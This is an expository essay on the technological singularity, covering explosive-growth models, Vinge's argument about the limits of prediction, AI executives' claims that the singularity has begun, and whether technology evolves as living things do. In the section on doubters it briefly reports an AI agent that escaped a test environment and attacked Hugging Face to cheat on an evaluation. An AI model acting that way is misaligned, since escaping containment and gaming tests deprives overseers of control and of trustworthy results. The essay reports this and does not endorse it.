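Roodman does not expect infinite output. He defends the exercise by arguing that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. If output can feed back into every ingredient of production, including technology, standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes it. Yet American output per person has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while the country's population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. He takes this as a reason to think that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and could either explode, most plausibly through AI, or collapse by damaging something it depends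 on. The argument makes it harder to treat the last two centuries as the natural state of an economy, but it does not establish when an explosion or collapse would happen.

### Growth at the technological frontier

Much recent world growth has come from poorer countries catching up, so the United States is a better place to look for acceleration caused by new technology. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) finds that US output per hour of work grew 1.79% a year from 1870 to 1920 and 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, but only 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once, and that computers have affected a narrower part of it.

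ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) also reports a slowdown, with output per hour growing 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year since. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at the earlier rate and about 44 at the later one, whereas the doubling time would shrink if growth were hyperbolic. Gordon's explanation is more open to dispute than his numbers, because the great inventions of the past give little evidence about whether another one is coming.

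William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he published in 2021. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace workers and other inputs. If replacement is easy, falling computer prices lead firms to buy so much computing that capital earns a growing share of national income and growth accelerates. Otherwise, cheap computing becomes a small part of total costs and the remaining inputs limit growth.

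Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in total capital were both rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels his model requires. His data predate the current AI boom, but the tests are still useful because they identify figures that would change well before growth became explosive.

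### Whether AI labour could restore the loop

AI could restore Kremer's loop. Higher output no longer produces more people, but it can pay for more computers, and if AI systems can do the work of researchers, more computers mean more ideas. Hanson adds that firms could make and retire machine workers as needed, whereas human workers take decades to raise and educate. He explains that earlier inventions had no such effect because farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small part of a rich economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of its income, so only a replacement for human labour in general could transform the whole economy.

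Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. In this literature, explosive growth commonly means world output rising by more than 30% a year. More capital produces more output, part of which becomes new capital, and this loop can continue without better ideas.

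The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one parameter can determine whether these models predict runaway growth. Suppose that machines do all the work and output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of capital, including AI workers. Runaway growth then requires α to be above 1, just as it required r to be above 1 in the growth equation. Nobody knows the value of α for such an economy because none has ever existed.

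The objection rules out a literal infinity but is much weaker against very fast growth. If α is 0.9, people invest a constant share of output and capital never wears out, capital would have to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by half. The harder question is whether AI can do nearly all the work, because α would be considerably lower if a few essential tasks still needed people, or if land or energy were scarce.

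National statistics so far show little sign of the loop. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier spending on AI. But Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A single good year would also be poor evidence of a lasting change, since productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s and then slowed again.

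In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November how much the boom had added to American output through spending. Investment in data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not count towards American GDP. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices was included.

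These are one-off increases in the level of output, built up over about two years, and they measure demand for AI rather than anything AI has produced. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation because he considers the signs of them "debatable and not large". The American figure understates the effect on the world economy, since the imported chips and servers add to output in the countries that make them. Furman projects that if spending on data centres continues at the pace he expects by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have been.

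## Whether there is a point beyond which the future cannot be foreseen

Forecasts like Furman's assume that past experience is still a usable guide to the next few years. Vinge argued in 1993 that it will stop being one when machines become more intelligent than people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create minds greater than their own, and those minds will then drive events.
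2. People cannot model the thinking of a mind that exceeds theirs.
3. Human forecasts will therefore fail for whatever happens after such minds arrive.

Vinge supported the second step mostly by analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run such simulations faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this point first. They had once set galactic empires in the far future, but now even an interplanetary civilisation seemed to belong to an era they could not imagine.

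Speed alone would not make the future unforeseeable, because people given enough time could follow the conclusions of a human-like mind running a million times faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity and contrasted it with a strong form that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight. His argument depends on the strong form, in which people would be in the dog's position.

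Vinge nevertheless guessed at what lies beyond the singularity. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and he listed human extinction as one possibility. According to Fisher and Severini, he was surer in his 1983 article that the singularity would come than of how, and he considered the technical process unpredictable but "not important".

### What a weaker chess player can predict

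A club player who faces a world champion cannot predict the champion's moves. Anyone who could do so reliably would only have to play the predicted moves to be as strong as the champion. But the club player can predict, with great confidence, that the champion will win. On the Elo scale, a player with an advantage of d points has an expected score of:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point advantage has an expected score of 0.99. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap in ability grows, even though the moves become harder to predict.

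The club player also knows that the rules prevent a bishop that starts on a light square from ever reaching a dark one, no matter who moves it. Physical laws would limit a superhuman mind in the same way, so a forecaster could still rule out some futures.

The third step of Vinge's argument therefore does not follow from the second. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes several writers who do not reach Vinge's conclusion. Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment, accept that a smarter agent's actions are uncertain but deny that people are "epistemically helpless" about them. Bostrom doubts that the world after a singularity would be unpredictable. For example, he expects that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

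Predicting the winner still depends on knowing what the champion wants. A champion who has taken a bribe may lose on purpose, and the players' ratings would not predict that. Similarly, if people do not know a superhuman machine's goals, they cannot say what its success would look like. But this difficulty comes from the unknown goals, and a much less intelligent machine with unknown goals would also be hard to predict. Researchers might reduce the difficulty by learning to shape or inspect a machine's goals, even if they could never follow its reasoning.

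Chess is also simpler than the world because nobody cares what happens to the pieces except as it affects the result. If people know that a machine is trying to eliminate a disease and can do it, they can predict that the disease will disappear. But they may not know whether the machine will use a vaccine, a drug or a change to human genes, and the side effects could matter more than the disease. A contest between two equally capable machines would be even harder to predict, because people wouldn't know which one would win.

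Some of this ignorance would exist even without superhuman minds. Anyone who could have predicted the full content of quantum mechanics in 1900 would already have discovered it. Human science has always made the distant future unpredictable in this way, and faster science shortens the period we can foresee. If progress became ten times as fast, a forecaster who can now usefully foresee twenty years ahead could foresee only two.

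Vinge's argument thus proves that people could not predict how a much more intelligent mind would pursue its aims. If they also did not know the aims, they would know little about the results. But the argument does not prove that they would know nothing. Vinge himself assumes that people could foresee some of the consequences when he hopes that they can choose the initial conditions of the singularity, because otherwise they would have no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

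### A break between past and future

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, asks whether the past would still help people understand such a future. In *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018), he argues that ideas of history, change and the future depend on one another. Enlightenment philosophers imagined a better future and then described the past as the way towards it. In Condorcet's history, the tenth epoch, which had not happened yet, gives the first nine their significance. Stories of this kind have a single subject, such as humanity or reason, which remains the same subject as it develops through stages.

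Simon thinks that current expectations of technology no longer fit this pattern. In *The Transformation of Historical Time* (Simon, 2019), he says that people now expect "unprecedented change", which they cannot understand by connecting it to earlier experience, or even to earlier events on a timescale longer than human history. His favourite example is the technological singularity, a sudden event that would create a new kind of being instead of developing an existing one, so a historian could not treat it as the next stage of human progress. He takes no position on whether a singularity will happen.

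The evolutionary-process view depends on continuity, which is missing from Simon's picture. If human history is one stage of a longer process, a singularity must be a later stage of the same process. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treats it as one point on the curves he fitted to the milestones of evolution. Simon regards "big history", a single history from the big bang to the present, as a remnant of the older way of thinking. He shares one idea with the evolutionary view, that history should cover more than human affairs.

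The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a process can be continuous in its causes and still be unpredictable. The first cells had chemical causes, but knowing the chemistry of the lifeless Earth would not have let anyone predict birdsong. Vinge himself expected human models to fail, yet he placed the world after the singularity in a tradition of change and cooperation that might be older than life. He also compared the arrival of superhuman minds to the rise of humankind, which would give it at least one precedent. An absolute break would rule out Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will spread through the universe.

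A weak point in Simon's (2020) case for such a break is his claim, in an excerpt from his book *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, that whatever follows the point of no return is beyond human reasoning because it is no longer under human mastery. People understand many things they do not control, such as eclipses, which astronomers predict centuries ahead. Losing control to machines would be a momentous change even if people fully understood what was happening to them. Simon gives a good account of how expecting a singularity differs from expecting progress, but his claim about human reasoning depends on the future being absolutely unpredictable, which Vinge's argument fails to establish.

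### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Several leaders of AI companies have said since early 2025 that the singularity is near or already under way.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elon Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
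| July 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| By August 2026 | Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "The singularity is here" |
| December 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are on the eve of the singularity" |

Altman's three statements do not agree. He placed the world past the event horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and on the day before it in December. The 2025 statement came from an essay that described a gentle singularity, in which people gradually get used to each new ability of AI. In December, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Altman was talking about models much smarter than people, and he described "full" recursive self-improvement as something companies had yet to start. He seems to have changed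 what he means by "singularity", so the statements do not track progress toward a single event.

The metaphor of an event horizon adds to the confusion, because an event horizon is a point of no return and also hides what lies beyond it from outside observers. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes the two statements from 2025 in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and takes the horizon as a point of no return, at which a machine becomes able to improve itself without help. Yudkowsky used "event horizon" for the limit to foresight. Someone could believe that people can no longer stop the process and still think they can foresee where it is going.

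All four men run or helped found AI companies, so they have inside knowledge and also a commercial interest in being believed. Vinge expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace as it approached, but thought its arrival might still be a surprise. The announcements fit that prediction, but people would make similar ones in a false alarm.

Clark (2026) made the fullest case in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October. He defines the singularity as a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI systems had contributed solutions to famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes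 problem about the motion of fluids. He also said that biologists had used AI systems to design viruses from scratch, and that these systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He was especially impressed that most of these results came from the same general-purpose models.

He also cited test scores, including about 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that this score covers 295 problems and leaves out a separate tier of 43. It also describes a test that Clark did not cite, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for an average of less than $3 each. The physicists who set the problems corrected several of their own answers after models gave different ones, but they cautioned that AI agents had not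 yet led any new advance in theoretical physics.

The mathematical evidence has become stronger since the lecture. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026) calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

### What the doubters reply

Some replies use a different definition of the singularity. Days before Altman's July statement, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes the technology analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been working on a task that people gave them, and OpenAI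 was able to shut them down. Jackson is right that the incident does not prove a singularity, but none of the three usual meanings requires machines to choose their own goals, and an intelligence explosion could start with machines that did exactly what their makers asked.

Klainerman objects more directly that nothing comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, though he accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of the software they learn with. He compares the problem to making life from simple chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components but have not made them keep one another going. This comparison sets a higher standard than the growth models do, because a cell dies if an essential process stops, whereas an AI research loop can gain strength while people still do some of the work.

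He also asks what training objective could lead a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, since current systems work towards targets that people set. The human brain evolved without any such objective, so the lack of one does not show that machines can't make conceptual leaps. Klainerman can fairly ask anyone who predicts an explosion to explain how machines would make these leaps. A prediction of faster research doesn't need that explanation, because AI could speed up a great deal of science without ever producing a theory like Einstein's.

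The philosopher Williams thinks reasonable sceptics should dispute the speed and scale of the coming change but not its direction. In a 2022 tournament he cites, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved it in July 2025. But the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has held up surprisingly well. The period was therefore not unpredictable, although success at predicting other things was a poor guide in this case.

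### Which meaning the evidence fits

The evidence fits accelerating change best. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. This supports accelerating change more directly than Clark's examples do, because a list of impressive results does not measure the speed of science as a whole. According to an IMF staff note cited by EconoTimes, the economic effects will depend on how widely people adopt AI, so science could speed up well before most people notice a difference.

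An intelligence explosion would require the acceleration to sustain itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and manage the computing infrastructure. Altman's December remarks also imply that the explosion has not begun, since he said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if companies "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

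The speakers' own forecasts count against the claim that foresight has ended. Altman could not make a confident prediction about 2029, but he predicted that people in 20 or 30 years will be amazed at how badly we live now, and that the common cold will have disappeared. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he says that the order of events may be very hard to predict but that the trend is certain. The club player has similar knowledge about the champion, but Altman has much less reason for confidence, because nobody has seen a superhuman mind shape events before. He wants limits on AI partly so that people can continue to make good predictions, which would make no sense if they had already lost the ability.

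In his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", Clark forecast better health, greater wealth and more time with loved ones. According to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he also described a future with a billion virtual scientists, compared with about ten million human researchers today. If the event horizon were the limit of foresight, he could not make such forecasts from inside it. He said the benefits depended on people exercising "proper foresight and restraint".

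## Whether technology evolves as living things do

The evolutionary-process view also claims, independently of any forecast, that technology has developed by the same kind of process that produced plants and animals. Biologists can describe that process precisely enough to check whether tools, programs and AI systems go through it too.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions:

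1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differences in reproduction: some kinds of individual survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
3. Inheritance: parents that reproduce more than average tend to have offspring that do so too.

A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify how inheritance has to work, and wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic.

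In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that the third condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage, so only the trait has to be heritable. The copying doesn't have to be accurate either, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

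Genes meet all three conditions, and so do simpler molecules in a test tube. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group mixed strands of RNA with chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. When the group added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. With unlimited supplies and equal numbers at the start, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by about 40,000 to one within an hour. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

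Stone tools vary, and toolmakers copy some designs more than others. Inheritance is harder to explain, because a handaxe does not make another handaxe. A toolmaker looks at several axes, perhaps watches a teacher, and makes a new axe. If each toolmaker aims for the average length of four axes chosen at random, the variance in length falls to a quarter of its original value after one round of copying and a sixteenth after two, unless mistakes restore it. If everyone copies the average of all the axes in the group, a new axe resembles its models no more than it resembles any other axe, and inheritance in Godfrey-Smith's sense disappears. Stone tools therefore evolve only where toolmakers copy particular axes or teachers.

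By contrast, a software library, a collection of code that other programs use, has clear inheritance, but its offspring are hard to count. In 2014 programmers found a serious security flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and developers responded by starting two separate versions, LibreSSL and BoringSSL. Each began as a copy of OpenSSL's code and then changed, so inheritance was more exact than it usually is in biology. Android phones contain copies of BoringSSL, but almost none of those copies will give rise to a new version. They resemble the cells of a leaf, which multiply but leave no descendants once the leaf falls. A library that everyone uses and nobody modifies is therefore very successful if every copy counts as offspring, but has no offspring at all if only new versions count.

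An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. When developers train a copy of a model with public weights for a new purpose, the copy inherits most of the original's abilities. Developers also build on some models far more often than on others, so all three conditions hold.

A company's main model fits them less well. If its developers train each new version from scratch, the new version may share its predecessor's design and training data but none of its weights. If they keep retraining the same system, it has no offspring. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes this as persistence without descent. He compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits acquired during life, because each update keeps what the system has learned. Training also differs from natural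 selection because it usually adjusts one set of weights repeatedly to reduce errors, rather than choosing among competing offspring.

### Theories of technological evolution

In his 1863 letter, Butler described machines as a new kingdom that had grown out of the animal kingdom, as animals had from plants. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He also looked for signs of descent in machines, such as useless parts left over from an ancestral type, and thought that clocks might die out like the early reptiles if everyone switched to watches.

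Butler's joke contains an argument that people improve machines because it benefits them, and that each improvement makes people more dependent on machines. He expected humans to end up like horses and dogs, treated well because their masters need them. He was less consistent about reproduction. He wrote that humans would always produce young machines, but a few lines later he wrote that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in providing them.

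The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a less biological theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argues that people create new technologies by combining existing ones and exploiting newly discovered natural effects. Engineers made the jet engine, for example, by combining compressors, combustion chambers and turbines, which already existed for other purposes, rather than through a long series of small changes to the piston engine. In this theory, a technology's ancestors are its components, and it may have dozens.

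Arthur's claim is more than a metaphor because people can test it. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006) describes a simulation he ran with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak. The program started with one very simple logic circuit and wired circuits together at random. It kept any combination that met one of a list of needs and made it available as a component for later circuits. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including some that add numbers, but this depended on the list including simpler needs, because the circuits that met them served as stepping stones. The simulation makes it plausible that combination and selection can build complex technology without foresight. However, Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs, so the simulation does not show that technology can evolve without people who want things.

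In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses "technium" to mean the connected system of all human tools, institutions, laws, art and software. He calls it a seventh kingdom of life. His literal claim is that the technium has tendencies of its own, such as towards greater complexity and diversity, that do not come from anyone's intentions.

Lewontin's conditions cannot apply to the technium as a whole because there is only one, with no rivals to outbreed and no offspring to inherit its traits. Its parts may evolve by natural selection, but any tendency of the whole system needs another explanation. Kelly also observes that technologies rarely go extinct, and found that manufacturers still made new versions of the tools on a page of an 1890s mail-order catalogue. By contrast, the great majority of species that ever lived have died out. People can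 revive an old design from a drawing or a surviving example, but they normally cannot revive an extinct species.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore starts from replicators, Richard Dawkins's 1976 term for anything that makes or causes copies of itself. The first replicator is genes. The second is memes, the habits, stories and skills that people copy from one another, which she wrote about in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She later proposed a third, digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human help, and called its units "temes" and later "tremes". In her theory, a new kind of evolution starts only when machines carry out all three steps, which is the clearest such condition in the four theories.

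Some systems now meet Blackmore's condition within narrow limits. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model writes variants of a computer program, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the basis for further variants. People still choose the problem and the scoring criteria. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution does not require replicators, because it can work with much looser resemblance between parents and offspring. On this view, a third replicator would be a new example of evolution, but technology might have evolved long before one appeared.

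These theories have led to little measurement. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, notes that the idea of Darwinian cultural change had been around for about forty years, but journals of sociology, politics and history contained few calculations of cultural fitness. Lewontin had made a similar complaint about biologists in 1970, saying that they widely accepted selection among units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence.

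### How two microbes became one cell

A stronger claim is that people and their technology are merging into a new kind of organism. It draws on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes that made life more complex, from the first populations of replicating molecules inside compartments to human societies with language. In most of these changes, entities that could once reproduce independently could then reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into animals and plants.

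Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its usable energy, show how this happens. They descend from bacteria that lived independently until, probably between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago, one began living inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. When the host divided, each daughter cell inherited some of the bacteria, so the success of each partner came to depend on the other. Some of the bacterial genes then disappeared and others moved to the cell's nucleus, as The Scientist's *The Shrinking Mitochondrion* explains. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes, compared with the thousands typical of free-living bacteria, and can no longer live outside a cell.

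The merger did not remove every conflict. Lewontin describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora*, known as "poky", in which abnormal mitochondria take over the cell, apparently by stopping normal ones from multiplying. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that competition between mitochondria could harm offspring that inherited them from both parents. Animals usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which avoids this.

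Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also emphasised changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the evolution of language. Rainey separates these from transitions in individuality, which produce a new unit of selection. A technology can therefore transform how information is stored and transmitted without creating a new organism. Printing, for example, greatly increased the number of books, but it did not make printers and their presses reproduce as a single unit.

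### Digital information and the biosphere

The biologists Gillings and Kemp and the communication scholar Hilbert argue in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that a major transition is already under way. They compare the amounts of digital and biological information, counting every four pairs of DNA letters as one byte.

| Store of information | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| One genome for every person alive | 1 × 10^19 |
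| All digital storage in 2014 | 5 × 10^21 |
| All the DNA in all the cells on Earth | 1.3 × 10^37 |

Digital storage was thus about 500 times the first total, but it would have to grow about 2.6 million billion-fold to match the third. Gillings and colleagues expect this to take about 110 years if storage keeps growing by 30 to 38% a year, but that figure fits only the higher rate. At 30% it would take about 135 years, and at 20% about 195.

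Growth at any of these rates for a century is a bold assumption. Even if engineers could store one bit on every atom of silicon, matching the storage of the world's DNA would take about 5 billion tonnes of silicon. The comparison also changes for information transmitted rather than stored. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that living things transmit roughly a billion times as much information per second as technology does.

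The totals are also weak evidence about evolution because they count identical copies. A colony of a billion identical bacteria adds a billion genomes to the biological total, and a billion downloads of one film would add a great deal to the digital total. Lewontin's conditions do not include quantity, so a small population of molecules in a test tube can evolve even though a warehouse full of unread discs cannot.

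Their other evidence is more relevant because it concerns how digital information changes. Digital copying can be far more accurate than DNA copying, which makes roughly one mistake in every hundred million to ten billion letters. People share some messages and videos millions of times and ignore others. Most of the 750 million edits people had made to Wikipedia were deliberate, so Gillings and colleagues consider digital selection more Lamarckian than Darwinian. They think biological and digital information might compete, or combine in a "superorganism" whose parts divide the work with little conflict.

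As evidence that the merger has begun, they cite cochlear implants, automated stock trading and the third of American marriages that begin online. These examples show that people depend on digital technology and that it influences who has children with whom, but not that a person and a machine reproduce together. When a couple who met through a dating site have a child, the child inherits their genes but not the site's algorithm.

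### Humans and AI as a single individual

In September 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg made the more cautious proposal in *PNAS* that selection could begin to act on humans and AI together as people come to depend on AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes their opening paragraphs, which describe an AI system spread across society that does not replicate but learns from people and influences them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would serve as the centre for information.

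A system that doesn't replicate gives the combined individual no obvious way to have offspring. Rainey acknowledges this problem in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He writes that lasting AI systems of this kind can change how selection acts on humans, but that they fall largely outside full Darwinian individuality unless the human–AI whole reproduces. He considers two other routes more promising. AI systems might replicate and evolve independently and then form partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did, or parents might pass AI systems on to their children.

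Rainey had worked out the second of these routes in his 2023 paper, where he suggests that an outside rule can make a group evolve as a unit before its members have any tendency to cooperate. He calls such a rule a scaffold. In one experiment, 60 small wells each held a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, researchers discarded half of the mixtures and used samples from each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both colours survived because selection among the mixtures overcame selection among the cells.

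For humans, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Families would then differ in their AI systems as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations of genes and AI led to more grandchildren than others, the combination would evolve. Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other over time, until the law was no longer necessary. His work with bacteria shows that the first step is possible, but he bases the later steps on models of how partners evolve. He thinks it very unlikely that whole societies will become organisms as beehives have, because societies do not produce offspring societies that resemble them.

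If a combined individual did emerge, humans might not control it. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, an energy supplier under the nucleus's control. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's role, and that having created AI would not protect them. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual would not automatically be a cognitive one. Selection could act on a human and an AI as a unit even if they did not share a mind.

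Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, reaches a similar conclusion from computer science in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He starts from John von Neumann's analysis, in which a machine needs three things to build a copy of itself: a set of instructions, a device that builds what they describe, and a device that copies them for the offspring. Cells have equivalents of all three. Since carrying out stored instructions is computation, Agüera y Arcas concludes that life has been computational from the beginning.

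Agüera y Arcas supports this with an experiment he and his colleagues described in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 short strings of random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. They did not reward copying, and at first almost nothing happened. But in about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and spread within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first replicators formed when simpler pieces of self-copying code combined. He regards such mergers, or symbiosis, as the main source of complexity in life, and the joining of humans with their machines as the latest such merger.

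The experiment is good evidence that replication can begin without a designer, at least in a computer that people have built and programmed. It does not show whether humans and machines form one organism. The two are interdependent, since people would struggle to feed 8 billion without machines, and machines would soon stop working without people. But as with Kelly's technium, there is only one global combination of humans and technology, and it has no offspring, so Agüera y Arcas's sense of "symbiosis" requires less than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions do.

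### Designers, borrowing and dependence on people

Critics of the comparison with life often object that people design technology. Mutations happen regardless of what an organism needs, whereas engineers change a product to solve a problem. Domestication is a partial reply, since dogs and maize evolved even though breeders decided which ones would reproduce. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important division between natural and artificial selection. But early breeders could only choose among variants that had already appeared, while engineers also create new ones.

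Godfrey-Smith answers that variation does not have to be random. A population can evolve even if new variants tend to be improvements, although selection may then explain less of the result. Suppose a drug company tests 10,000 compounds and finds one that works. Selection among the compounds explains most of the company's success. If an engineer calculates the right thickness for a beam at the first attempt, the success comes from the engineer's knowledge and owes almost nothing to selection. Most technology lies between these cases, so it can satisfy Lewontin's conditions even though design explains much of its usefulness.

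Lewontin himself came to doubt that culture evolves in this way. Godfrey-Smith cites a 1999 paper by Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin as one of the few that require random variation. The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied to them in *Culture does evolve* (2005), arguing that biological and cultural evolution, despite their obvious differences, both depend on competition between heritable variants of information. Both sides agree that people plan, but they disagree about whether Darwin's explanation still applies to a process that includes planning.

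A second objection is that ideas pass between lineages. Ilya Tëmkin and Niles Eldredge (2007), in *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution*, tried to reconstruct the family trees of two musical instruments, the cornet and a Baltic zither. Makers had borrowed from one another so freely that a branching tree could not represent the history properly. Programmers also borrow between lineages when they copy a fix from one version of a software library into another.

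Bacteria evolve even though they also exchange genes with unrelated bacteria, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids. Antibiotic resistance spreads between species this way. Bacteria borrow less than technologies do, however, since a bacterium gets nearly all its genes from the cell that divided to produce it. A smartphone has no single parent and takes its battery, camera, screen and radio from separate industries. Borrowing on this scale does not prevent selection, but it makes it harder to say what is evolving. Batteries or cameras may form clearer lineages than phones do.

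The third objection, which Butler had noticed, is that machines need people to reproduce. Gillings and colleagues reply that an animal also cannot reproduce if it lacks energy or its reproductive system is damaged. Their comparison is weak, because a healthy animal's body contains the means of producing another animal, and no robot can yet build a copy of itself from raw materials. Viruses make a better comparison. A virus can copy itself only by using the machinery of a living cell, yet viruses evolve very quickly. Spiegelman's RNA also evolved, although it could not make the enzyme that copied it.

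Viruses evolve even though they depend on hosts to reproduce, so technology's dependence on people does not mean it cannot evolve. A computer virus, like a biological one, can spread even though it harms its host, but most other technologies last only while someone finds them worth making, buying or copying. Their evolution depends on human preferences, much as the evolution of flowers depends on what attracts bees.

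### What would show that a transition had happened

Writers who look for a human transition disagree about when it occurs. Gillings and colleagues place it in the present, and Rainey in a possible future. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which closed groups of early humans, each with its own culture, had already become higher-level organisms at least half a million years ago. People have depended on tools and on one another throughout that time, so growing dependence on technology cannot settle the question.

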